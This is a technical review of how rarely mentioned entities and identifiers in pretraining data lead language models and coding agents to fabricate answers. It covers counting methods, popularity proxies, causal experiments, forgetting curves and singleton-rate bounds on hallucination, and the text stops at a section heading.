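# How training-data frequency affects whether language models invent rare names and identifiers, and what this means for AI agents

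## Rare entities, identifiers and how their frequency is measured

Large language models answer factual questions well when the subject appeared often in their training data, and tend to invent details when it appeared rarely. The invented answer is usually plausible, such as a believable birthplace for a person or web address for a piece of software. This matters most for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools, running commands or changing files, because they act on the names they produce.

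Suppose a user tells a coding agent to "clone librepods", meaning to copy the project of that name from the code-hosting site GitHub. GitHub files every project under its owner's account, so the command also needs the owner's name, which is kavishdevar and can't be inferred from "librepods". Unless the agent searches, it has to supply the owner from memory. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) open *Beware of Agentic Botnets* with this example and note that users remember project names, while the owners' names are often obscure.

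Memory here means the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model processes an enormous body of text and at each point predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one). An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the true continuation slightly more probable. This procedure does not store facts as separate entries. Each web page containing "kavishdevar/librepods" makes the model slightly more likely to complete one half of the identifier with the other. Answering from the weights alone is called parametric recall. The alternative, retrieval, is to fetch documents, search results or registry entries and answer from those.

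An entity is a particular thing with a name, such as a person, a paper, a software package or a disease. An identifier is an exact string that picks out one entity in some system. Examples include package names, repository addresses, medical codes and DOIs (the permanent codes of scholarly articles). People can refer to an entity loosely and still be understood, but an identifier with one wrong character points to something else or to nothing.

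### Why most entities are rare

An entity's pretraining frequency is the number of times, or the number of documents, in which it appears in the pretraining text. These frequencies are extremely uneven, in a way that linguists first noticed with ordinary words. George Kingsley Zipf ranked the words of a text from most to least common in the 1920s, and found that frequency falls in proportion to rank. Lestrade (2017), in *Unzipping Zipf's law*, writes the law as

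frequency = C / rank

where C is a constant that depends on the text. The second most common word appears half as often as the first, the third a third as often. (The French stenographer Jean-Baptiste Estoup may have seen the pattern before Zipf, according to *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's Laws*.)

For a million entities, the most famous of which has a million mentions, the formula gives 1,000 mentions to the entity at rank 1,000, ten to the one at rank 100,000, and one to the last. The top thousand entities account for about 52% of all mentions. Nine in ten entities have ten mentions or fewer, and this long tail of rarely mentioned entities accounts for about 16%.

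Real text follows the formula only roughly. *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts* (Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral, 2016) fitted three versions of the law to more than 30,000 books, and the best version fitted a little over 40% of them. Very rare words also drop off faster than the simple formula predicts. Entity frequencies still follow the same general shape. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counted mentions of 215 countries and territories in the training text of OLMo 2, one of a family of models from the research institute Ai2 whose training data anyone can download. China appears 441 million times and Luxembourg 6.8 million. Even Luxembourg is far more common than most named entities. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) searched an earlier OLMo corpus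 for the English-named entities in a large public database. About two thirds appeared fewer than 1,000 times, and only about 5% appeared more than 100,000 times.

Wikipedia has the same lopsidedness. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, tallied how many hyperlinks in the English edition lead to each entity:

| Hyperlinks to the entity | Number of entities | Share |
|---|---|---|
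| 1 | 993,000 | 23% |
| 2–10 | 2.2 million | 51% |
| 11–100 | 967,000 | 22% |
| 101–1,000 | 141,000 | 3% |
| more than 1,000 | 13,000 | 0.3% |

And these are things notable enough for an encyclopedia to link to. Most software packages and most scholarly articles never get that far.

### Kinds of wrong answer

A fabrication is a specific, plausible answer that is false or names something that does not exist. For example, if a model invents an owner for the librepods repository, the address it gives has the right format but doesn't point to a real repository.

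A wrong detail about a real thing does less damage. A model might give the correct address but date the project to 2022, when the repository dates from September 2024. The user still gets the right code, although the date is also a fabrication, since it is specific, plausible and false, and it would also count as an error on a quiz.

An outdated fact has a different cause. If the developer moved librepods to another account next year, a model whose training data ended before the move would still name kavishdevar as the account. That answer was correct when people wrote the training text, and more training on the same text would make the model more likely to repeat it.

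A model abstains when it declines to answer or responds that it does not know who owns librepods. This is better than inventing an owner, but a model that always abstained would be useless, even though it would never be wrong. To abstain at the right times, a model must have lower confidence when its answer is likely to be wrong. This depends partly on calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy.

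### Counting in the training text

To show that rarity leads to wrong answers, researchers need to know how often an entity appeared in the training data. This is difficult to measure because an entity can have many names and can share a name with many other entities. Entity-linking software addresses this by using the context of each mention to match it to an entry in a catalogue such as Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia.

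Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, ran an entity linker over 2.1 terabytes of pretraining text, which took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. For each quiz question, they identified the main entity in the question and the main entity in the answer, then counted the documents that mention both. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", a document counts if it mentions Dante and Florence. They needed to count both because, among questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents, the count for either entity alone no longer tracked whether models answered correctly.

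The method is noisy. Kandpal and colleagues checked documents for 300 questions by hand and found that 33% contained the answer and another 27% contained something relevant, for a precision of about 60%. These errors largely average out over thousands of questions, but they matter when checking whether one particular fact appeared twice or never. The researchers also excluded every question with a count of zero because they thought the linker had probably made a mistake. That was reasonable for their purpose, but it leaves the rarest facts unmeasured.

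They compared counts across five separately collected corpora and found that the rankings agreed closely, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. Researchers studying a model with secret training data can therefore use an open corpus to estimate these rankings, at least for trivia. The questions mostly concerned facts that appear in hundreds to tens of thousands of documents, so the rankings may well agree less closely for obscure package names.

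Gottesman and colleagues got much cleaner counts by working on a smaller scale. They labelled mentions of entities in English Wikipedia using hyperlinks, an entity linker and a program that works out what phrases like "the team" refer to, then trained their own models on Wikipedia alone. The labels distinguish Buffalo the city from Buffalo the football team. When they used the labels to retrieve passages about an entity, at least 97% of the passages concerned it, even as they retrieved more. That share fell to 84% with a plain search for the entity's official name, and to 27% with a search that ignored capitals and included nicknames. However, the counts cover only Wikipedia, and commercial models learn from far more text.

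Plain string searches are still popular because they work on corpora of any size. Many use Dolma, an open collection of web pages, scientific papers, code, books and social media that Ai2 built for OLMo, described by Luca Soldaini and colleagues in *Dolma* (2024). He and colleagues needed 20 hours to look up 100 entities in it with an ordinary search command, and 20 minutes once they had built a compressed index. They added up the counts for all of an entity's known names. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, did the same for the 7.4 trillion tokens behind OLMo 3, after using another language model to remove ambiguous names. For example, "Us" is a listed alias of the United States, and its count would have been far larger than all the others.

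Infini-gram, the usual search tool, is case-sensitive, so a careful count has to add up the differently capitalized variants. The indexed corpus may also differ slightly from the model's training data. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) describes its OLMo 2 figures as approximate because they come from Dolma 1.7, which is similar but not identical to the mixture Ai2 used.

A total over all of an entity's names can also hide differences in recall between those names. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked models the same question about the same entity under different names. Pythia-12B correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when asked about him under his pseudonym, Jack Back. In a preliminary test, 23.7% of such pairs had one right answer and one wrong. Across 13 models, spelling changes did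 less harm than aliases and abbreviations. Accuracy rose with the frequency of the particular name, and often also with the entity's total frequency. A single number per entity is therefore too coarse, since a user who types an unusual name for a well-known entity may get the accuracy typical of a rare one.

String counting is more reliable for identifiers. A full address such as kavishdevar/librepods has one standard form and one meaning, so an exact search finds mentions of it and little else. Short names can be ambiguous. Another project in the study by Spira and colleagues is called Kronos, and a count of that word would mix the software with the Greek god. A project can also have thousands of mentions by its short name but hardly any that include its owner, and an agent has to recall the two together.

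### Popularity as a substitute

Most leading models have secret training data, so outside researchers cannot count how often an entity appears in it. Instead they use a popularity proxy, a public number that should rise and fall with pretraining frequency. In *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), Alex Mallen and colleagues introduced PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about entities ranging from famous to obscure. They measured popularity by monthly Wikipedia page views. Page views are easy to collect, whereas linking entities across billions of tokens takes a lot of computing or gives noisy results, and OpenAI had not released the training text of GPT-3, one of the models they tested.

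Mozafari and colleagues compared page views with actual counts for 2,000 entities and found an average rank correlation of about 0.76. Among the rarest entities it fell to about 0.10, which is almost no correlation. The sample included only the 200 most and 200 least mentioned entities of each type they had drawn, which raises the overall correlation. Comparing only rare entities with each other lowers it. Even so, page views seem reliable for telling famous entities from obscure ones, but nearly useless for ranking the obscure ones. Gottesman and colleagues likewise found that the number of passages mentioning both subject and answer tracked their models' accuracy better than page views did.

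Other proxies can also misstate how often a name or identifier appears in training data. A paper's citation count keeps growing after a model's training data ends, and many of the texts that cite it don't include its DOI. Package downloads include those by automated build systems, which can fetch a package millions of times without anyone writing about it. GitHub stars, which users click to bookmark a project, reflect current popularity. The list compiled by Spira and colleagues includes projects created in 2025 that already had more than 20,000 stars, but these projects cannot appear in training data that ended in 2024.

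### Rare, too new, or nonexistent

That last case is easy to mistake for rarity. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a review by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), separates a "New Tail" of facts that postdate the training data from a "Forgotten Past" of old facts that few people write about today. Whether librepods postdates the training data depends on the model. Dolma 1.7 stops in 2023, before the project existed, so it contains nothing about librepods for a model to learn. The OLMo 3 data run to the end of 2024, when librepods was three months old, and might contain a few mentions. A sister project made up for a test would be absent from both.

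Rare, new and nonexistent entities need different remedies. More exposure in training could help with a rare entity. If the entity is newer than the training data, the model needs an up-to-date source. If the entity does not exist, a question about it has no correct answer, and the model has to reject the question.

Names of nonexistent things can still be common in training text. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore separates newly invented places from fictional ones such as Quahog, Rhode Island, which probably appears many times in a model's training data.

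The reverse error, treating absence from a corpus as proof that something does not exist, is harder to avoid. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) built more than 60,000 fake terms and names by recombining pieces of real ones, such as "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival", and kept those with no exact match in Dolma 1.7. They acknowledge that a real thing would also pass this filter if the corpus missed it or if it got its name after 2023. A search for librepods would presumably have found no match either.

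They then compared how often models abstained on fake names, on rare real ones (at most 15 matches) and on common ones (at least 500). Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention rates on fake names correlated much more strongly with those on rare names (0.755) than with those on common names (0.322). General caution cannot explain the difference, because a model that abstained on everything would also abstain on common names. These rates cover whole sets of names, so they don't show whether a model could tell a particular rare package from one that doesn't exist.

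## The evidence that accuracy rises with training-data frequency

Kandpal and colleagues counted the relevant pretraining documents for thousands of quiz questions, then plotted accuracy against those counts. They tested two main families of models with public training text. The GPT-Neo models, from the research group EleutherAI, have between 125 million and 20 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). The BLOOM models, from the BigScience collaboration, have between 560 million and 176 billion.

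The questions came from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two widely used sets of factual questions. Each prompt contained four solved examples followed by the test question, with no reference text to consult. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched an accepted one. They grouped the questions by number of relevant documents (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on) and averaged the accuracy within each group.

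On TriviaQA, BLOOM-176B answered about 25% of questions correctly when around ten training documents mentioned both the entity in the question and the answer, and more than 55% when around 10,000 did. Accuracy therefore rose by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in documents, or about three points for each doubling. It rose with document count in every model tested, but it also depended on model size. Even on questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, BLOOM-176B was over four times as accurate as BLOOM-560M.

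Newer models show the same trend, at least when popularity is used as a proxy for training-data frequency. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) sorted questions by the Wikipedia page views of their subjects and found that Llama 3 8B answered 5% correctly in the least viewed group and 52% in the most viewed. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) tested whether models could identify who wrote scholarly papers. Across models and disciplines, they invented authors less often for highly cited papers.

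Kandpal and colleagues also estimated how large a model would need to be to match human accuracy on rare facts. They took the Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents and plotted BLOOM's accuracy against the logarithm of model size. The points fell very close to a straight line (R² = 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit). Extending that line to human accuracy gave more than 10^18 parameters. The paper's introduction gives 10^15 instead, which is still about 5,700 times the size of BLOOM-176B.

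Neither figure is a reliable forecast. The largest BLOOM model is about 300 times the size of the smallest, and reaching a quintillion parameters means extending the line by a further factor of several million. Accuracy also can't keep rising in a straight line, because it can't exceed 100%. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) found in *Predictable Confabulations* that an S-shaped curve in model size and topic frequency fits recall of scholarly references.

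### Removing the documents

These curves don't show that the documents caused the correct answers, since obscure questions might be difficult for some other reason. To test this, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a 305-gigabyte collection of English web pages. They picked 100 TriviaQA questions from each frequency group, deleted every document relevant to those questions (about 30% of C4), and trained a second model on the rest.

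The second model did significantly worse on questions that had lost many documents. Accuracy barely changed on questions that had lost only a few, because the original model already did badly on them.

Since both models answered the same questions, the difficulty of the questions can't explain the drop. The second model was trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general, but that probably explains only a little of the drop. The experiment is therefore good evidence that models learn these answers from these documents.

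The deletion experiment is weaker evidence of how much each additional document helps, because the researchers deleted either all of a question's documents or none and never compared the same fact with ten documents and with a thousand. The comparison between frequency groups is still a correlation, since famous facts may differ from obscure ones in other ways. Accuracy on the rarest facts was already so low that deleting their documents reveals almost nothing about them.

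### How repeated mentions build a memory

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) followed individual facts through training. They continued pretraining partly trained OLMo models on the original data, but inserted 120 passages written by GPT-4 about fictional things, such as the fortieth government of Mars. Because the facts were invented, the models could not have seen them before.

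Forty of the passages appeared in the training data ten times, word for word, 100 training steps apart. (A step is one update of the weights, here on about 4 million tokens.) Another forty appeared ten times in different paraphrases, and the last forty appeared once. At each step the researchers measured the probability the model gave to the correct ending of test sentences. Some sentences repeated the passage exactly, some paraphrased it, and some required the model to combine several statements.

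The probability jumped shortly after each appearance and then fell. If the next appearance came soon enough, its gain added to what remained of the earlier ones. Exact copies produced bigger jumps than paraphrases, but those gains faded faster, and by the end of the run the remaining gains were similar for both.

Forgetting was quick at first and then slowed down. The share of the gain that remained fell by a roughly constant amount for each tenfold increase in the number of steps. For the 7-billion-parameter model midway through pretraining, with paraphrased passages and paraphrased test sentences, that amount was 0.23. This gives approximately

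share of the gain left after t steps = 1 − 0.23 × log₁₀(t)

So 54% of the gain is left after 100 steps, 31% after 1,000 and 8% after 10,000. The gain reaches zero after about 22,000 steps, or roughly 90 billion tokens.

A toy example shows what this does to rare facts. Suppose that each mention makes the right answer ten times as likely, starting from 1 in 1,000, and that each gain then fades according to the formula. Take a fact that comes up every 10,000 steps. Just before a new mention, 0.08 of the latest gain is left, plus 0.01 of the one before it, and nothing from older ones. The total is 0.09. Ten to the power of 0.09 is about 1.23, so the probability of the right answer has risen only from 0.1% to 0.12%. Other gaps between mentions give these results:

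| Gap between mentions | Mentions in 1.5 trillion tokens | Tenfold gains left before the next mention | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | about 3,600 | 21.9 | close to 100% |
| 1,000 steps | about 360 | 1.98 | about 10% |
| 10,000 steps | about 36 | 0.09 | 0.12% |
| 30,000 steps | about 12 | 0 | 0.1% |

Three tenfold gains raise the probability from 1 in 1,000 to certainty, so a fact mentioned every 100 steps gets there easily. A fact mentioned every 30,000 steps starts from nothing at each mention, however long training lasts. The tenfold figure is arbitrary, and with a smaller gain, facts would need more frequent mentions. Adding the gains is more realistic, because Chang and colleagues found that the first mention helped most and later ones each helped by about the same amount.

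They call the longest gap between appearances at which a model can still learn a fact the "learnability threshold", and suggest that many long-tail facts fall beyond it. They estimated this threshold by tracking forgetting for about 1,500 steps and extrapolating to more than ten times that length. They also measured the probabilities of the answers without checking whether the models would produce them.

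Other results suggest a gradual decline instead of a sharp cutoff. BLOOM-176B correctly answered about a quarter of the questions that had around ten relevant training documents, although some of the correct answers may reflect lucky guesses or counting errors. Gottesman and colleagues found that their 1-billion-parameter model learned some facts with one to ten mentions and forgot some with more than a thousand. A model may also encode facts that it fails to recall, since *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that frontier models encode rare facts almost as often as popular ones but have much more trouble recalling them.

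### Other explanations for errors on rare facts

Questions about rare facts do not appear to be harder in themselves. Kandpal and colleagues checked this using Natural Questions items that five people had answered with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, taking four people's answers as the key and scoring the fifth person. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents, and so did GPT-Neo models when given the paragraph containing the answer.

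The rare questions are therefore no harder to understand, but their answers could still be harder to guess. Someone who doesn't know where an Italian poet was born might guess Florence and be right fairly often, whereas nobody would guess that the owner of librepods is "kavishdevar".

Random assignment solves this problem. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on web text to which they had added book passages, biographies of made-up people, and quiz questions with answers. They randomly chose whether to add each text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, so an item's difficulty did not affect how many copies it got. They also deleted existing documents that matched the added texts, to keep the counts accurate.

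More copies generally led to better memorization. In models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy raised accuracy on questions from PopQA. This experiment is stronger causal evidence than the deletion experiment because it compares different numbers of copies, not only all or none.

This evidence has a weakness of its own: the models had seen the test's questions and answers in training. Memorizing a text does not always teach a model something it can use. On WinoGrande, a set of language puzzles, when models had seen an item in one format and were tested on it in another, they did worse than on items they had never seen.

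Wei and colleagues also tested whether a book's popularity affects memorization independently of the number of copies. They inserted passages from popular and unpopular Project Gutenberg books into the training data. With equal numbers of copies, the smaller model memorized both kinds about equally well, and the larger model did only slightly better on the popular books.

Varied wording is harder to separate from frequency, because a fact mentioned a thousand times usually appears in many different sentences, while one mentioned twice can appear in two at most. Earlier experiments described in *Facts in Stats* (2025) taught models invented facts and then trained them further on questions. The models could recall a fact only if they had seen it in several sentence patterns, and more variety helped considerably. Wei and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter model that had seen many paraphrases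 of a biography was better at supplying personal details from a name alone than a model that had seen the same number of exact copies.

So part of the benefit of extra documents in ordinary training text probably comes from varied phrasing. The deletion experiment can't separate this effect from that of the number of documents, because deleting a fact's documents removes all of its phrasings at once.

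Inconsistent naming seems less important for rare facts. A passage might call someone "the 47th president" or just "he", which could make the fact harder to learn. Gottesman and colleagues found that, for facts with one to ten mentions, the training passages named both entities explicitly whether or not the model later got the answer right. Explicit names went with correct answers only among more common facts, and the difference was mostly small.

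Differences in how new the facts are can't explain much of the pattern in the TriviaQA and Natural Questions results, since those question sets date from 2017 and 2019, before the release of the training collections for GPT-Neo and BLOOM. They also can't explain the results from Chang and colleagues, whose invented facts were all equally new to the models. If models do worse on newer facts because fewer people have written about them yet, that is itself an effect of low frequency.

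Two facts that appear equally often in training can have very different chances of recall, because the timing of the mentions and the size of the corpus also matter. When Wei and colleagues inserted texts only in the first quarter of pretraining, the finished model had not memorized them. When they inserted the texts only in the last quarter, the model memorized more than when they spread the same texts over the whole run. Models also memorized less from the same number of copies in a corpus of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion, which fits the idea that models forget facts during long gaps between mentions.

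Obscure things may also have poorer sources. Gottesman and colleagues reduced this problem by training only on English Wikipedia, and frequency still made a large difference. Their models answered 7.4% of PopQA questions correctly overall, but 66% of those whose two entities often appeared together. Some difference in quality may remain, because Wikipedia articles about obscure subjects tend to be shorter. Random insertion avoids the problem, since any text can get any number of copies.

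The biographies in *Hubble* included details such as birthplace and occupation, as well as a long random identifier called a UUID. Given most of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens could supply a missing detail with almost 100% accuracy after training on 16 copies. Given only the person's name, it did much worse. An agent told to "clone librepods" likewise has little more than a name to work from. The model also memorized some details, including UUIDs and email addresses, differently from others, so a model can learn one fact from a document and miss another.

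### Predicting which answers are wrong

Frequency can affect accuracy on average but still be a poor guide to whether a particular answer is correct. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, tested this using n-grams (runs of n consecutive tokens) instead of entities. This method needs no entity linker and also works for questions such as who said "I think, therefore I am".

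The researchers indexed the 1.3 trillion tokens of training text for RedPajama-INCITE, a family of open models. They then tested the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions on three sets of questions. The models had to answer TriviaQA and NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions, from memory, while CoQA supplies a passage that contains the answer. For each question, the researchers counted how often every run of one to five tokens appeared in the training text and averaged the counts. They also counted how often the one-token and two-token runs in the model's answer appeared there, and how often the whole answer did.

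The measure of success was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Question counts reached only about 0.6 on TriviaQA and NQ-Open, and had no measurable relationship with correctness on CoQA. The probability that the model assigned to its own answer was a better predictor on all three datasets.

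An AUROC of 0.6 is close to what a rise in accuracy like BLOOM's, from 25% to 55%, would produce. Suppose half the questions concern rare facts, with 25% accuracy, and half concern common facts, with 55%. In a random pair of one correct and one wrong answer, the correct one is about the more common fact 43% of the time and about the rarer one 12% of the time. The remaining 45% of pairs are ties, and counting each as half gives an AUROC of 0.66.

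N-gram counts probably do a little worse than this because they measure wording as well as facts. For example, a question about who wrote the Communist Manifesto, published on February 21, 1848, contains the n-gram "on Feb 21", whose frequency has little to do with who wrote the book. Ordinary phrases can also be missing altogether. About 44% of the five-token n-grams in NQ-Open questions, including "asked king to send him", appear nowhere in the 1.3 trillion tokens.

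Zhang and colleagues then trained small classifiers to recognize wrong answers, using equal numbers of right and wrong ones. They compared classifiers that used only the answer's probability with others that also used n-gram counts and the probability of the question. With a simple decision tree, the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model's error detection was:

| Question set | Answer probability only | With counts and question probability |
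|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 77.3% | 78.1% |
| NQ-Open | 58.8% | 72.7% |
| CoQA | 71.2% | 72.8% |

The improvement on NQ-Open is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Results varied by several points between runs, and a simple cutoff on the answer's probability already reached 64.2%. A small neural network improved only from 54.6% to 58.8%. In one tree the researchers examined, a single branch caught 57 wrong outputs. In the examples they give from that branch, the model repeated the question label from its prompt and gave no answer, which is a formatting error unrelated to rare facts. They describe their findings as correlational.

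Some errors become more common as the subject becomes more popular. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, one kind of wrong answer, which resembles correct recall in the model's internal activity, rose from 1% for the least viewed subjects to 14% for the most viewed. A system that accepted answers about famous subjects without checking them would miss these errors. Medical codes may be a larger exception. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) found almost no correlation between a concept's frequency and invented codes, but it counted concepts in hospital discharge summaries rather than in training text.

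## Why facts seen only once lead to errors: the singleton-rate bound

Experiments show that models recall rare facts badly, but they don't show how many errors to expect from a given body of training text. Theoretical work that began in 2023 shows that, under certain assumptions, a pretrained model's rate of false statements must be at least roughly the fraction of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. The argument doesn't depend on how neural networks work. It builds on a statistical method that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing.

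### Estimating what a sample has missed

Suppose you draw ten sentences at random from a large collection of sentences about birthdays. Four give Albert Einstein's birthday, three give Marie Curie's, and the other three are each about a different person. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next sentence is about someone new is the number of people who appeared exactly once, divided by the number of sentences drawn. Here that is 3/10, or 30%.

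To see why, we can remove one of the ten sentences and treat it as the next draw. If it is about Einstein or Curie, it adds nobody new, because other sentences about them remain. The removed sentence adds someone new only when it is the only one about that person, which is true of three of the ten. Any of the ten could have come last.

An item with probability p appears exactly once in N draws with probability N × p × (1 − p)^(N−1). Dividing by N gives its average contribution to the estimate, p × (1 − p)^(N−1). The same item stays unseen with probability (1 − p)^N, so its average contribution to the missing mass, the total probability of all unseen items, is p × (1 − p)^N. The two contributions differ only by a factor of 1 − p, which is very close to 1 for rare items.

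Facts that appear once can therefore be used to estimate how common unseen facts are. In the theory, a model can memorize all its training data, including facts that appear once, and still make errors on facts that never appear. Real models do worse because they often forget a fact mentioned only once.

### Arbitrary facts

A model doesn't need to have seen a fact in training if it can work the fact out. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, distinguish systematic facts, which follow from rules, from arbitrary facts, which don't. A model that has learned how numbers work can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen that comparison, but it can't use a rule to work out that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday.

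Birthdays are arbitrary in this sense. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

### The 2023 bound

Kalai and Vempala first posted their result in 2023. They considered a model that generates statements without being asked anything. Its training documents are independent draws from a fixed source, each containing at most one arbitrary fact and no errors. With at least 99% probability over the possible training sets,

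fabrication rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts / possible false statements) − 7/√n

where n is the number of documents. The singleton rate, which they call the monofact rate, is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n. The ratio of true facts to false statements is usually tiny, because most plausible sentences about someone's lunch are false.

Miscalibration here measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in the source. If a model is calibrated, statements that it generates with a probability of about one in a million each have, on average, a frequency of about one in a million in the source. In everyday use, calibration instead means that confidence matches the share of correct answers.

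Calibration leads to errors when the training data leaves out some facts. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the source are about people missing from the training data. A model that matches the source must give about 20% of its probability to birthday statements it has never seen. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones (ignoring leap years), and the model can't tell which is true, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements.

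The model could avoid these errors by never mentioning unfamiliar people, but it would then predict real text less accurately. Kalai and Vempala compare this with text prediction on a phone. After "tuna", a good predictor suggests "sandwich" or "salad", since people often write those words next. If the same predictor writes whole sentences about who ate what and when, most of those sentences will be false.

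Kalai and Vempala's bound also requires all unseen statements to be equally likely to be true, given the training data. To keep the error term from growing with n, these statements must also have the same expected frequency. Kalai and Vempala also prove that some nearly calibrated models fabricate no more often than the singleton rate, so nobody can prove a much higher minimum under the same assumptions.

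### Adding questions and abstention

People usually ask models questions, and models can decline to answer. Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Edwin Zhang added questions and the option to decline to the theory in a 2025 preprint. *Nature* published a revised version in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues).

In their version, each question has a list of possible answers, all equally likely to be correct, and the answer to one question gives no information about any other. The training data consists of N questions, each paired with either the correct answer or "I don't know", which never counts as an error. A question is a singleton if it appears with its correct answer exactly once in the training data. The singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by N.

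The theorem, number 2 in the preprint and number 3 in *Nature*, holds with at least 99% probability for any training method:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/(smallest number of wrong answers) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration

The error rate is the share of wrong answers when questions come up as often as they do in the training data. Frequent questions therefore count for more, so the error rate on obscure questions alone can be far higher.

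The singleton rate stands in for the missing mass, the chance that the next answered question is one that the training data never answers.

The term with the number of wrong answers allows for the probability that the model may assign to valid responses even when it rates them as unlikely. Its numerator is 2 because each question has two valid responses, the correct answer and "I don't know". For birthdays, the term is 2/364, or about 0.5%.

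The term (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where ln is the natural logarithm, accounts for two effects of chance. The number of singletons gives only an estimate of the missing mass, and a model might guess unusually well. Both effects shrink as N grows.

This bound defines miscalibration more narrowly than the 2023 bound does. The definition covers only responses to which the model gives a probability above 1/(smallest number of wrong answers), which is 1/364 for birthdays. Miscalibration is the difference between the total probability the model gives these responses and their total frequency in the source.

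#### How the proof works

The proof relates answering questions to sorting responses into valid and invalid. Half of the responses to be sorted are correct ones from the source, and half are random wrong answers. A response is classed as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/(smallest number of wrong answers to any question), and otherwise as invalid. Kalai and colleagues prove that the error rate in answering is at least twice the error rate in sorting, minus small correction terms and a term for miscalibration.

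On questions that the training data never answers, this sorting is no better than chance. The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, treats the missing answers as if they were drawn at random after training, when the model's probabilities are already fixed. It can do this because nothing in training depended on those answers. The model may label a wrong answer valid or a right answer invalid. If both kinds of mistake are weighted equally, the expected error is exactly one half, whatever labels the model gives.

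Twice one half is one. The model therefore gets nearly all of the missing mass wrong, unless miscalibration makes up the difference.

### Birthdays, then identifiers

For example, birthday questions might have a singleton rate of 20% and 364 wrong answers each. With a million training examples, the natural logarithm of N is 13.8, so the allowance for chance is (35 + 82.9)/1,000, or 11.8%. The minimum error rate is 20% − 0.5% − 11.8% = 7.7%, before subtracting miscalibration. With a hundred million examples, the allowance falls to 1.5% and the minimum rises to 18%.

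Kalai and colleagues also describe a simple calibrated model that nearly achieves the minimum. It memorizes every answer in the training data and guesses at random among the possible answers to the other questions, apart from abstaining as often as the source does. The theorem includes an upper limit on this model's error rate:

| Training examples | Allowance for chance | Minimum error rate for a calibrated model | Upper limit for the memorizing model |
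|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 32.9% | none | 24.1% |
| 1 million | 11.8% | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 1.5% | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 0.2% | 19.3% | 20.0% |

With fewer than about 330,000 examples, the calculated minimum is below zero, so it doesn't constrain the error rate. The minimum rises with more data only because the singleton rate stays at 20% in this example, but in practice more data can change that rate.

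The 20% is the share of training examples that are singletons, which can be much smaller than the share of facts that are singletons. In the earlier example of a million entities whose mentions follow Zipf's law, half of the entities have a single mention if fractions are rounded down. Those 500,000 mentions are about 3.6% of the 14 million total. A calibrated model would therefore need to err on only about 3.6% of questions drawn from that mixture. Kalai and Vempala note that in such distributions the share of entities that appear exactly once often stays constant as a dataset grows.

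An identifier usually has far more possible wrong answers than a birthday does. The owner's name "kavishdevar" is one of about 3.7 quadrillion strings of 11 lowercase letters. Even if only 100,000 of them were plausible account names, the term for wrong answers would fall from 0.5% to 0.002%. With a hundred million examples and the same singleton rate, the minimum error rate would rise from 18.0% to 18.5%.

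The increase is small because a birthday question has 364 wrong answers, so a random guess is right about once in 365 attempts. A random guess among 100,000 account names is almost never right. The term is much larger for questions with few wrong answers. It is 2/3 for a multiple-choice question with four options and 2 for a yes-or-no question, so the theorem gives no useful minimum for either.

### Calibration applies mainly to base models

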